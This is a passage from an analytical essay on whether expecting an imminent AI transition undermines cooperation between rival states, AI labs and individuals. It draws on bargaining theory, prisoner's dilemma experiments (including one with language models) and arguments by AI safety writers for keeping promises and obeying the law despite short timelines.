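The essay offers much less on power. It accepts that people's desire for power over others remains a problem, and that status, which depends on having more than someone else, can also limit agreement. It asserts that defence could be made stable between very unequal parties but leaves that subject for later. This is a serious gap, because the case for weaker cooperation is strongest for someone who expects money to become worthless and power to become permanent.

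Bostrom and colleagues partly fill the gap by arguing that most people's desire for power is also quickly satisfied. Most would much rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. That seems right about most people, but less clearly so about those who reach the top of governments and AI companies, who would be the ones negotiating.

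### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

The political philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their place in society. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people are similarly ignorant about superintelligence, since nobody is sure when or where it will arrive or who will build it. Parties who dislike large risks should therefore want a form of insurance, in which whoever builds it shares some of the gains.

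To continue the example, suppose resources grow a thousandfold and whoever wins the race takes 90%. If the odds are even, each state values the race at 6.40 (the average of 7.50 for winning and 5.30 for losing). A guaranteed half is worth 6.91, so both should sign an agreement that guarantees it. This insurance is worth more when the loser would get less. If the winner would take 99%, for example, the race is worth only 5.29.

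In this example, both states can gain from a deal unless the result is certain, even when everyone knows who is ahead. The usual objection is that the leader then has no reason to insure. A state does refuse to share equally once it puts its chance of winning above 73%, but it might still accept a larger share. A state with an 80% chance of winning would take any guaranteed share above 58%, while its rival, with a 20% chance, would settle for anything above about 16%. A split of 70 to 30 would therefore make both better off.

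Disagreement about who is ahead can do more damage than knowing who is ahead. If both states believe they have an 80% chance of winning, each demands at least 58% of what there is to share, so no split can satisfy both. American and Chinese leaders might easily be in that position, because each side can see its own secret projects but has to guess at the other's.

As insurance, an agreement is also best made while both sides still think they might lose. Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan, described earlier, would offer China a share of the benefits only once an American victory was certain. By then the United States would have nothing left to insure against, and its only reasons to make the offer would be generosity or the wish to avoid a last desperate attack.

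### A danger common to every side

Rivals who cannot agree on how to divide the gains may still all want to survive. Bostrom and colleagues describe several ways poor coordination could lead to disaster. Developers racing to be first might spend less on safety research, refuse to wait while colleagues test their controls, and avoid any safety method that slows a system down. A superintelligent system might also discover a weapon so cheap to build that only unusually strict worldwide surveillance and restraint could contain it.

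A common danger changes the prisoner's dilemma, though it doesn't always solve it. In one version of the game, two rivals get 3 points each if both keep an agreement not to race and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose that racing, by one side or both, creates a danger that lowers each side's payoff by 3 points on average. Racing alone now brings 2 points, which is less than the 3 from keeping the agreement. But if the rival races, holding back brings −3 and racing brings −2, so each side wants to keep the agreement only if it trusts the other to do so. If a second racer would add enough danger to lower each payoff by more than one further point, holding back becomes the better choice whatever the rival does.

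If a government expects the transition soon, it is harder for it to leave the danger to a later government. It also has less time to build the trust that the agreement needs, and may then fear its rival more than the disaster.

A common danger can also favour dominance by one actor over agreement between equals. Bostrom and colleagues mention that one way to stabilise the world would be to let a single actor gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to stop others from doing something catastrophic. An official who takes that idea seriously, and trusts only their own country in the role, could treat the fear of disaster as a reason to race other countries for that advantage.

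The danger gives outsiders a claim to be included. Bostrom and colleagues use the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would bear her share of the risk from superintelligence. They argue that fairness requires that she also get a share of the benefits if it goes well. This argument is about what the racing countries owe everyone else, and it gives those countries a self-interested reason to cooperate only if outsiders can make trouble for them.

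### Why a shorter horizon can speed up bargaining

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) shows that a long future can delay agreement between states, even though it favors cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Before states can keep an agreement, they have to choose one of many possible agreements, and they usually disagree about which. If the terms will last for decades, getting better terms is worth more, and each month of delay matters less by comparison, so states that give more weight to the future hold out for longer.

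In Fearon's model, two states can cooperate on either of two deals. State 1 gets x a year from the deal it prefers and y from the other, while state 2 gets 1 − x and 1 − y. Until one gives in, they lose c₁ and c₂ a year from having no deal. Both discount the future at a yearly rate r. If they do not settle at once, the expected delay is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

Halving r doubles the delay. In one of Fearon's examples, x is 1, y is 0, both costs are 5 and r is 0.1, which gives an expected delay of one year. If both states come to expect a 20% yearly chance of a transition that ends all payoffs, r rises by about 0.22 and the expected delay drops to less than four months.

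The same belief makes the deal harder to enforce, so a short timeline helps only if the parties can check on each other quickly. Suppose the state with the worse deal could gain 10 a year by cheating until its rival found out, when the deal would end permanently. Without the belief, the agreement holds if the rival can detect cheating within about four years, but with it the limit falls to about 15 months. If monitoring is too slow, Fearon expects no serious bargaining, or perhaps a vague agreement that each side signs for political reasons.

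Fearon's evidence from two rounds of trade talks suggests that negotiators made their best offers only when they believed time was really running out. In the Kennedy Round, the decisive concessions came in May 1967, just before the American government's authority to negotiate expired. In the later Uruguay Round, negotiators let one deadline pass in December 1990 and, after Congress granted an extension, another in June 1993. A forecast that superintelligence will arrive in 2029 might lead negotiators who believe it to make their best offers, but those who doubt it have reason to wait.

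The early Cold War fits the other side of the theory. In 1955 the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American arms production indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. He was prepared to pay for an arms race because he expected better terms later. Fearon accepts that the difficulty of monitoring prevented some agreements until satellites could photograph missile sites, but he thinks disagreement over terms was the larger obstacle.

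The model is limited to two possible deals. When states can propose any compromise, the theory is consistent with both immediate agreement and long delay. Fearon also admits that he cannot measure how heavily leaders discount the future, so he offers the cases as a preliminary test.

Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, avoided the measurement problem by running a laboratory experiment. It used Fearon's earlier model of shifting power, so it tested the fear of future weakness rather than haggling over terms. In each round, one player proposed how to divide a prize. The other could accept or force a lottery, which cost both players a fee and gave the winner the whole prize from then on. The second player's chance of winning the lottery was 70% in the first round and 30% afterwards, which gave that player a reason to force the lottery early.

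Tingley ran the game with 36 people who faced a 30% chance of another round each time and 36 who faced a 70% chance. After some practice, players with the shorter horizon rejected 51% of first-round offers, compared with 63% for those with the longer one. That gap could be chance (p = 0.08), but among offers of at least half the prize it was wider (45% against 61%) and statistically significant. So the shorter horizon did reduce conflict, but by much less than the theory predicted. Under the theory, players with the shorter horizon should have rejected no first-round offers. They rejected some partly because proposers offered less than the theory predicted.

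More importantly, this argument conflicts with the lock-in argument. Fearon notes that states may find it harder to agree on an international regime when they expect it to be stronger. Parties who think their terms will bind everyone for a million years have more reason to hold out for better terms than trade negotiators do. A short timeline can make it easier to agree on something temporary, such as two years of mutual inspections, but not on a constitution for the world after the transition.

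Europe in 1914 shows how badly an imminent decision and lasting consequences can combine. Tingley quotes the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, who argued that the shadow of the future was short because many Europeans expected war or a peaceful shift in power to settle control of the continent soon. They did not become easier to bargain with. Tingley adds that Van Evera also stressed the long-term struggle for control of Europe, so people expected a decision soon and thought its consequences would last. Someone who expects both a singularity and lock-in is in much the same position.

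### Whether the winner would keep its word

A lasting agreement is of little use if whoever wins can break it. This commitment problem applies particularly to insurance, because the party that owes the payment has just become powerful enough to refuse.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest, speculatively, that AI itself could solve this. Rivals could jointly design AI systems whose goals represent a compromise between them, then give those systems enough military power to enforce it. Neither side would have to trust the other's future intentions, but each would have to trust the AI systems and confirm that the other had not secretly made them loyal to its own side. Both would also have to hand over power before either had won, when the side that thought it was ahead would be most reluctant to do so.

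More modest tools might arrive sooner. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes AI systems that could search for agreements human negotiators would miss, monitor compliance impartially, and let parties check each other for specific threats without revealing everything else. These systems would not stop a dominant winner from breaking its word, but before anyone is dominant they could help parties detect cheating faster, as Fearon's model requires when the future is short.

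The size of the promise also matters, because a winner that would never hand over half of its gains might keep a promise to hand over a thousandth. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of it would pay every person $40,000 a year. If a state were rich enough to give everyone on Earth an excellent life with 0.1% of its income, whether it gave 0.1% or nothing would matter far more than whether it gave 1% or 10%. But a payment that small would not satisfy a rival that wanted security or a say in how the winner used its power.

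For that, the parties would need to spread power before the transition, for instance by dividing control of the chips that run the most advanced systems. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* gives a further, tentative reason to do so. After the transition, many people might each care a little about the same good causes but spend their resources on private wants. They could all be better off if they agreed to fund the causes together, and such agreements offer more to gain when many people hold some power than when one person holds nearly all of it. But dividing control requires whoever is ahead to give some up, and the leader becomes less willing to do so as its lead grows.

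## The case for keeping ordinary commitments whatever the timeline

Someone who expects a singularity by 2029 could abandon a ten-year research project, take a job testing AI models, and still repay debts, tell the truth and follow the same rules as everyone else. Several people who take the danger from AI very seriously recommend roughly this. They think a short timeline is a good reason to change what you work on, but not how you treat others. Their arguments differ, and some fail if a person is sure enough of the date.

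### If the forecast is wrong

The singularity may not come soon, or at all. David Thorstad claims that progress gets harder, and Harris's summary of his paper gives supporting figures. Chip makers doubled capacity about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by one leading estimate their research became eighteen times less productive over that period. Improvements in hardware also don't bring equal gains in intelligence. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent.

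Thorstad also finds the arguments for an intelligence explosion weak. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers can build at least proportionately more intelligent systems, and cited Alan Turing's work on the computer. Thorstad replies that such a case shows the relationship holding at one point, while an intelligence explosion requires it to keep holding as systems become more intelligent.

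Readers of the summary replied that AI became superhuman at chess and Go despite any bottlenecks, and that developers who run short of one input can often substitute another, such as by using computing power to generate training data. One asked what evidence would convince Thorstad, short of the event itself. Progress through 2026 strengthens that objection, because AI now does a growing share of the research behind its successors, which was largely hypothetical when Thorstad's paper came out. But progress can also be fast because companies keep spending more on it, as chip makers did. An explosion requires AI's contribution to research to grow faster than good ideas get harder to find. It is now hard to defend confidently ruling out an explosion or being nearly certain that one will happen in a particular year.

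Even modest doubt that a transition is coming can make it worthwhile to support an institution whose benefits arrive slowly. The institution in the earlier example cost 5 and was worth only about 3.5 to a believer who saw a 20% chance of the transition each year. If that believer allows a 20% chance that no transition is coming, the value rises to a little over 9. A chance of just over 5% is enough to justify the cost.

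Uncertainty about when the transition will come is also a strong reason to keep everyday promises. Suppose breaking a promise gains you 2 if the transition arrives before anyone can respond, and otherwise loses you trust worth 10. Breaking it is worthwhile only if you are more than 83% sure that the transition will come in time, and forecasters who disagree by fifteen years have little basis for being that sure. But if the gain is 50, because you expect the winner of a race to keep control for good, then being 17% sure is enough. Uncertainty about dates therefore gives rivals only a weak reason to keep an agreement not to race.

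### Policies that only make sense if time is short

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had been recommending "no regret" policies, which would help whether powerful AI arrived in 2030 or 2040. They included outside bodies to test AI models, better government monitoring of the economy, and more secure laboratories. But in March 2025, in issue 405 of his newsletter *Import AI*, he wrote that he worried powerful systems might arrive by late 2026 or 2027, and that these measures would then almost certainly fall short.

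The stronger measures he considered would do harm if the forecast is wrong. Laboratories with very tight security would be unpleasant to work in and might later abandon it. Compulsory third-party testing would slow developers down and could provoke a backlash, as he thought the debate over California's SB 1047 bill had shown. Dramatic demonstrations of how people could misuse AI might get politicians' attention, but if the harm never came, they would ignore the next warning.

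Clark offers no solution beyond discussing the trade-offs openly. All three measures change what people work on without requiring them to lie or break a promise. The demonstrations come closest to doing either because they put the speaker's credibility at risk. If no disaster has happened by 2028, an advocate who gave it a one-in-four chance by 2027 will be easier to believe than one who said it was coming. A testing law could also have an expiry date, which would limit the harm from being wrong.

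### Why the likeliest date may be the wrong one to plan for

Choosing between projects requires estimating how useful each would be on different timelines, as well as how likely each timeline is. Forethought's note on the leverage of work under different timelines compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Recruiting students is mainly useful on the longer timelines. Shares in today's leading AI companies are a better investment on the shortest, since rivals have less time to overtake them.

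The leverage of work against an AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The second factor matters because preventing a takeover achieves less if a handful of people then seize power anyway. Two of the researchers estimated this factor by multiplying the chances of avoiding several other disasters, such as extreme concentration of power. One got 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and the other got 0.044 and 0.068. Their figures differ widely, but both researchers rate the 2035 future higher, by 29% and 54%. Leaving aside which date is more likely, a person should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk by that much more than they could for 2035.

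Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well meet that condition. Donors probably don't, because it is hard to spend large sums well in a hurry. Suppose a donor thinks 2027 likelier than 2035, but could reduce the risk twice as much with the extra eight years:

| | 2027 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the timeline | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Reduction in takeover risk, in percentage points | 1 | 2 |
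| Value of the future without a takeover | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The donor should plan for 2035 while expecting 2027. The value estimates are very uncertain, though. The researchers describe many of their inputs as guesses and admit that they might have ranked 2027 highest on a different day. In any case, the calculation only ranks projects. It leaves out the trust a donor would lose with future partners by breaking a signed grant agreement to switch between projects suited to the two dates.

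### Bad decisions in an emergency

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, had met people who put parts of their normal lives on hold because they saw AI as an emergency. In *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*, Salamon (2022) argues that the right response depends on how long the emergency will last and how well anyone knows the way out. Skipping sleep makes sense if you have five hours to fix something, but not if you have a year. Working exhausting overtime makes sense if you know that paying the mortgage will save your home. When you don't know what will work, your health, curiosity and friendships are more likely to help than whatever you could gain by sacrificing them.

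Salamon would not have been surprised if the most dangerous period was two years away or more than thirty. Her advice depends less on the date than on how little anyone knows about making AI safe. A firmer forecast alone would not overturn it, but a reliable safety method that needed only hard work to finish might. Her list of resources to build up before advanced AI arrives begins with integrity and well-founded trust in one another's words. Both take years to acquire, and people who give them up early in a crisis are unlikely to get them back before it ends.

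Her evidence comes from watching colleagues and friends burn out, so it can't show how common the problem is. But one reader of her post admitted to being drawn to emergencies because every action in them feels forced. Someone in that frame of mind could easily decide they have no choice but to break a promise.

### Breaking the rules to save the world

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, thinks humanity's chances of survival are very poor but still opposes desperate measures. In an April 2022 essay, he called his attitude "dying with dignity". *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to that essay, summarises his advice as maximising the log odds of survival, a scale on which doubling a tiny chance counts as real progress.

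Yudkowsky asks his readers to imagine robbing a bank to give the money to the poor. The plan looks good if they count only the money, but it fails by the robber's own standard once they include the chance of arrest, the cost of insuring banks and the effect on a society where people do this. Yudkowsky expects unethical schemes for saving the world to fail in the same way. Lying to keep up morale or raise funds would also leave good people unable to coordinate when a real opportunity appears, because nobody could learn anything from what they say.

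He also warns against reasoning that we are doomed unless some assumption is true, so we might as well act as if it were. People who reason this way rarely stop at one assumption. A plan that rests on three independent assumptions, each with a one-in-five chance of being true, has less than a 1% chance of applying to the real world.

The reply describes talk of dignity as depressing and instead uses the card player's term "outs", meaning the cards that could still turn a losing hand into a winning one. That term may motivate people better, but it brings them closer to the habit Yudkowsky warned about, because a player who thinks only about the outs can forget how unlikely they are.

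Yudkowsky's argument is weaker for optimists. He says he won't abandon his ethics for a scheme that would fail, which leaves open what he would do if a scheme really would succeed. Astral Codex Ten's *What Deontological Bars?* defends rules that hold even when breaking them seems beneficial. A few people may be able to foresee that assassinating a bad leader would turn out well, but many more believe they can than actually can, so the rule against assassination works only if those few obey it too. The same goes for a laboratory that believes it alone can be trusted with superintelligence.

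The post does not fully settle when such rules apply. If people had to act as though everyone else would obey, Ukraine would have to disband its army. The best test the post offers is that you may break a norm if it has collapsed so badly that keeping it would mean cooperating while your enemy defects. That exception could cover much of the AI race, since a laboratory that suspects its rivals of secretly breaking a pause can claim that the norm has collapsed. The post acknowledges that overeager people will always look for signs of collapse. The rule therefore protects honesty much better than it protects an agreement between rivals who cannot check on each other.

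Firm rules can also protect people from their own rationalisations. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, uses the term *galaxy brain resistance* for how hard it is to abuse a style of argument to justify whatever you already wanted. Arguments from urgency have very little of it, since people have used a short timeline to argue both for outrunning China and for a joint regime with it. Buterin recommends adopting principles that override clever arguments, and avoiding incentives that would distort your judgement. For would-be safety researchers, he suggests refusing to work for any company that speeds up progress towards fully autonomous AI. People who agree that they need firm rules can still disagree about which ones. The blog Astral Codex Ten, for example, doubts that a rule against supporting AI companies binds anyone, now that tens of thousands of people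 work for them.

### Trust when there is no next time

In *Integrity for consequentialists* (Christiano, 2016), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano recommends that people who judge actions by their consequences choose as if each choice made everyone know they are the kind of person who would make it. If you are tempted to break a promise, you then have to consider what would have happened if the other person had known all along that you would break it. Usually, the promise would have been worthless to you both.

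Even if you expect a singularity soon, you have a reason to keep promises, because partners decide whether to trust you before it arrives, partly by judging your character. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, for example, you might get 3 if you both cooperate, 1 if you both defect, 5 if only you defect and 0 if only your partner does. If your partner cooperates only with people they expect to cooperate, and judges you correctly with probability q, your average payoff is 3q if you keep promises and q + 5(1 − q) if you break them. Keeping promises is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%, even though no one could punish you afterwards.

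But the calculation compares characters formed before your partner decides. After that decision, you still gain more by breaking the promise, so the argument works only for someone who won't recalculate at the last moment. Christiano accepts that some of his reasons depend on a disputed theory of rational choice, in which you follow the policy you would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

He also argues that secrecy helps a cheat less than it seems to. If the chance of discovery falls from 50% to 5%, he expects a discovered betrayal to damage trust about ten times as much, so the expected damage stays about the same. This is partly because people see cheating that was unlikely to be discovered as better evidence of character. The argument is rough and has no data behind it, and it depends on enough time remaining for the discovery to matter.

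His argument from efficiency depends less on timing. People who trust each other can make deals that would otherwise need elaborate enforcement. The more there is to gain from a deal over AI, the more you lose if others cannot trust you enough to make one.

Christiano's rule is less strict than it first appears. He would probably lie if refusing to answer a question would itself reveal a secret, and he treats breaking a promise as a downside to weigh against others. A critic replied that people trust those who follow society's usual standards, whatever a cleverer standard might recommend. Six years later, Christiano still broadly endorsed the rule but gave more weight to ordinary moral intuitions. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* explains why that might be wise: it is easier to trust someone who abhors lying than someone who avoids it to protect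 a reputation. A short timeline widens this difference in trust, because everyone can see that a reputation will soon be worth less, whereas abhorrence of lying doesn't depend on how much time is left.

### Rivals who want a different future

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith values the norms of a liberal society for more than their usefulness. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, he contrasts Clippy, a hypothetical AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips, with an imagined community of humans who love paperclips. These humans obey the law, fill their own garages with paperclips, and earn so much by honest work that they will eventually control most of the universe's resources. Although Carlsmith would consider a universe of paperclips a catastrophic waste, these people haven't killed or robbed anyone, so he thinks others may compete with them for unclaimed resources but must not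 attack them.

Anyone who expects lock-in will be tempted to treat a rival who would merely use the future badly as an invader. Carlsmith compares the contest over distant galaxies to two countries racing to settle empty land, which justifies much less than self-defence does. He also mentions practical benefits, such as having European scientists work on the Manhattan Project instead of for the Nazis. But the ethical reason doesn't depend on meeting your rival again, so it is just as strong right before lock-in as at any other time.

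Carlsmith doesn't claim to have settled where the boundaries lie, and he thinks preventing atrocities can justify crossing them. A government that sincerely expects its rival to impose a permanent tyranny could appeal to that exception.

### The time that carrying on would waste

If the belief is true, people who carry on as normal may be working on promotions and ten-year plans during the last years when anyone can affect the outcome. Clark, who had been recommending no-regret policies, makes a version of this objection in saying they would almost certainly be too little.

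Most of these writers would say that projects should change. Salamon wants people to do the obvious safety work, and Forethought would have some of them work directly on the 2027 scenario. *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters* suggests spending perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds on becoming more resilient, then going back to preventing the disaster. Ordinary commitments such as telling the truth and paying bills also take up very little of the time a believer expects to have left.

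The objection is much harder to answer when the commitment takes years to keep. A scientist may have three years left on a contract, or the law may require an agency to consult for two years before it regulates. Many of these commitments include a way out, such as a notice period or an emergency procedure. Using it openly does little damage to trust, because the other side knew about it from the start. If the agency has no emergency procedure, its officials can ask the legislature for one, though the legislature may refuse.

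An official who acted outside the law because of the forecast would be relying on it and putting their own judgement above the legislature's. Officials who felt equally sure about some other emergency could claim the same right. That is a good reason to obey the law, but if the forecast is correct, regulation may arrive after the disaster it was meant to prevent.

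## Does cooperation break down when people expect a relationship to end?

Economists have tested the horizon argument by paying people to play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with the same partner and varying how the game ends. If the argument is right, players should cooperate less when they are less likely to meet again. The first experiments, by Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan in 1978 and 1983, gave mixed results. Later experiments support the prediction, but players also cooperated a lot in games where standard theory predicts no cooperation.

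### Random endings and known endings

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, recruited 390 undergraduates in Los Angeles. In half of the sessions, a roll of a four-sided die after each round determined whether the game continued, with a probability of 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, players knew from the start that a game would last one, two or four rounds, which matched the average lengths of the die games. Both kinds of game should produce similar levels of cooperation if people cooperate more in longer games only because of their length, but the die games should produce more if people cooperate because of what a partner can still do to them later.

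In one version of the game, two cooperators earned 65 points each and two defectors 35 each, while a lone defector earned 100 and the partner 10. The other version paid each player 75 for mutual cooperation and 45 for mutual defection. Two hundred points were worth a dollar, and the average student earned about $19. No pair met for more than one game, so players could not retaliate against a partner in a later game.

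Students cooperated 9% of the time in one-round games, 27% when there was an even chance of another round, and 37% when there was a three-in-four chance. These figures exclude the first three games of each kind, when players were still learning. The table compares the games with an average of four rounds.

| Round | Cooperation with a 3/4 chance of another round | Cooperation when players knew there were four rounds |
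|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 35% |
| 2 | 41% | 22% |
| 3 | 39% | 19% |
| 4 | 35% | 11% |

In the last known round, players cooperated about as rarely as people who met only once. In the first round, both groups could expect to play the same number of rounds, yet the group with a known ending already cooperated less. Players whose game length depended on a die probably didn't overestimate how long they would play, since 93% of people in a separate check estimated the length of such a game correctly or too low.

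Small changes in the payoffs also mattered. With a 50% chance of another round, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium in the second version but not in the first, where the chance must be at least about 54%. Both players cooperated in 19% of rounds in the second version and 3% in the first. This is close to what the theory predicts, although 19% is still low given that both players could have gained by cooperating throughout.

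### People learn to respond to a short future

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a review by Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), pooled the raw data from 15 papers, with 2,415 players and 157,170 choices. The chance of another round affected cooperation much more once people had practice. For one set of payoffs, raising that chance from about 10% to about 90% increased the estimated rate of cooperation in the opening round from 49% to 62% in a person's first game, and from 20% to 81% in their fifteenth.

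People facing a singularity will have no experience of an earlier one. The modest first-game effect may therefore be the better guide to how they would react to a short timeline, at least if they don't apply lessons from other endings, such as the last weeks of a job.

The review also found that a long enough future does not guarantee cooperation. Mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium in all fourteen sets of payoffs it covered with a 75% chance of another round, yet first-round cooperation in the seventh game ranged from 0% to 76%. Much of the variation depends on how confident a player must be that the partner will cooperate before cooperating is worthwhile. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that cooperation falls as this required confidence rises, particularly when it is below 50%. In the earlier example, a three-year timeline raised the required confidence from 3% to 20%, which is within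 that range.

### How cooperation unravels before a known last round

Backward induction implies that selfish players who know which round is last should defect from the start. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018) tested this in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Students at New York University each played 20 or 30 games of four or eight rounds and earned between $12 and $35. In each round, both players got 51 points if they cooperated and 39 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector got 87 points and the cooperator 5 in the high-temptation version, compared with 63 and 22 in the low-temptation version.

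| Game | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rounds, high temptation | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Eight rounds, high temptation | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Four rounds, low temptation | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Eight rounds, low temptation | 80% | 88% | 3% |

Cooperation almost vanished in the last round of every version. But in the eight-round game with low temptation, people became more willing to cooperate at the start as they gained experience, which is the opposite of what backward induction predicts.

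Most players settled on cooperating for as long as their partner did, up to a chosen round, and then defecting. If you expect your partner to switch in round seven, you do best by switching in round six, and your partner can reason the same way. This reasoning, called backward induction, took hold very slowly. In the eight-round game with low temptation, the most common round after the first for cooperation to break down became about one round earlier for every ten games played. When Embrey and colleagues used each player's learning pattern to simulate 1,000 games, they still found cooperation in the early rounds of this game, but cooperation in the other three versions soon fell below 10%.

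Cooperation in the experiment depended on how much players could gain before the end compared with what they risked by trusting someone. The experiment also gives good evidence that the extra cooperation in longer games didn't come from people struggling to reason back through eight steps. First-round cooperation was similar in the four-round game with low temptation and the eight-round game with high temptation, even though the eight-round game needs twice as many steps of reasoning. In both games, a player has to be about 41% sure of a cooperative partner for cooperating to be worthwhile. A known end date several years away could therefore leave a lot of cooperation intact if the years before it are valuable enough.

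Some people never learn to defect first. Embrey and colleagues' *Online Appendix* (2017) describes an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. For about a week, players gradually began defecting in earlier rounds, and then the timing mostly stopped changing. About 40% of the players never defected before their partner did, even when this cost them significant money.

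### Why selfish players cooperate almost to the end

People who cooperate as long as others do can change how selfish players behave. Suppose you are a selfish player in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, you and your partner get 3 points each if you both cooperate and 1 each if you both defect. If only one of you defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Your partner is probably selfish too, but might play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying your previous move. You could defect in every round, or cooperate until round nine unless your partner defects first.

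If your partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns you 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points, while defecting throughout earns 5 + 9 = 14. If your partner always defects, cooperating in the first round and defecting afterward earns you 9 points instead of 10. You could gain 18 points or lose 1, so cooperation is worth trying if the chance that your partner plays tit-for-tat is above 1/19, or about 5%.

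*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) points out that a selfish partner then has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat. If your partner defects first, you learn that they are selfish, and you both defect from then on. Defecting in round one would bring them 5 + 9 = 14 points, while they get 9 × 3 + 1 = 28 if you both cooperate until the final round.

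Your partner should keep up the imitation as long as they are more than 50% sure that you will cooperate in the next round. If they wait one round before defecting, they lose 2 points now, because they get 3 instead of 5. But they gain 4 points in the next round if you are still cooperating, because they get 5 instead of 1. Their confidence disappears close to the end, when each of you knows that the other is looking for the right moment to defect.

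Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and the chance of tit-for-tat but not on the length of the game. With the payoffs above and a 10% chance, and setting aside equilibria that both players could improve on, all defection happens in the last 63 rounds, whether the game has 100 rounds or 10,000. The limit is very loose, and they expect the real number to be smaller. Cooperation can last even if both players know that the other is selfish and not a tit-for-tat player, as long as one is not quite sure what the other knows.

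Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the theory directly and found that it predicted behaviour well. They varied the chance that a player's partner was a computer playing tit-for-tat, and people cooperated more when that chance was 50% than when it was 0.1%. A later experiment by Cox and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the theory. They showed players how their partners had behaved in an earlier game, which should have removed much of the doubt that sustains cooperation under the theory, yet cooperation increased. Reputation probably explains part of the cooperation before a known ending, but some people may plan to cooperate until a certain round without thinking much about their partner's plans.

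### When players can respond almost at once

In *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012), games lasted exactly 60 seconds. When players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90% for most payoffs. When the minute was divided into eight rounds, mutual cooperation was less than half as common, and in one-round games it nearly disappeared. In further sessions, cooperation rose steadily as the rounds became shorter, and with one-second rounds it came close to the level seen when players could switch at any moment.

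Shorter rounds reduce the reward for defecting first. Suppose the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are for a full minute. If the minute is split into eight rounds, the first player to defect gains 0.25 points before the partner can respond. With sixty rounds, the gain is only 0.03. A player whose partner defects first also loses very little, so there is less reason to defect early as the end approaches.

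This suggests that the speed of detection could matter more to a pause in AI development than whether the pause has an end date. If each laboratory can detect a breach within two or three weeks, a three-year pause has about as many "rounds" as the one-second game. If detection takes four or five months, it has about eight. But a laboratory that won a permanent lead could use it to stop the others from responding, which defectors in the experiment could not do with their gains.

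### Language models in the same game

Language models can also respond to a shorter horizon. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from Google and OpenAI in tournaments against ten standard strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. They told each model the chance that a match would end after any round and instructed it to maximise its total score. The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0. The table shows the share of moves on which the two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, cooperated.

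| Chance that the match ends after each round | Google's Gemini | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's behaviour fits the theory well, since these payoffs can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 50%. OpenAI's model kept cooperating and did badly as a result. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies with better scores got more copies in the next phase. At the 75% setting, OpenAI's model had no copies left by the third phase, while Gemini ended with 16 of the 24 places.

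Three-quarters of the matches at that setting ended after a single round, so OpenAI's model was mostly choosing to trust partners it had just met and would probably not play another round with. Many people would admire that in a person, but competition can remove companies that behave this way even if most would prefer to cooperate. The tournament exaggerated this effect by squaring each strategy's relative score when it allocated copies. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, with small models that are now well behind the best, so the contrast is weak evidence about Google's and OpenAI's systems in general.

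Simpler learning programs also need a long enough horizon to cooperate. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that learn from their own rewards. In one game, cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner b. Among strangers who see each other's reputations only some of the time, cooperation is stable when the weight players put on the future, multiplied by the chance of seeing a reputation, is greater than c/b. If b is three times c, players must see reputations at least 35% of the time when that weight is 0.95, 44% when it is 0.75, and 83% when it is 0.4. Making it easier to see who has kept their word could therefore offset some of the effect of a short timeline.

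### From the laboratory to a singularity

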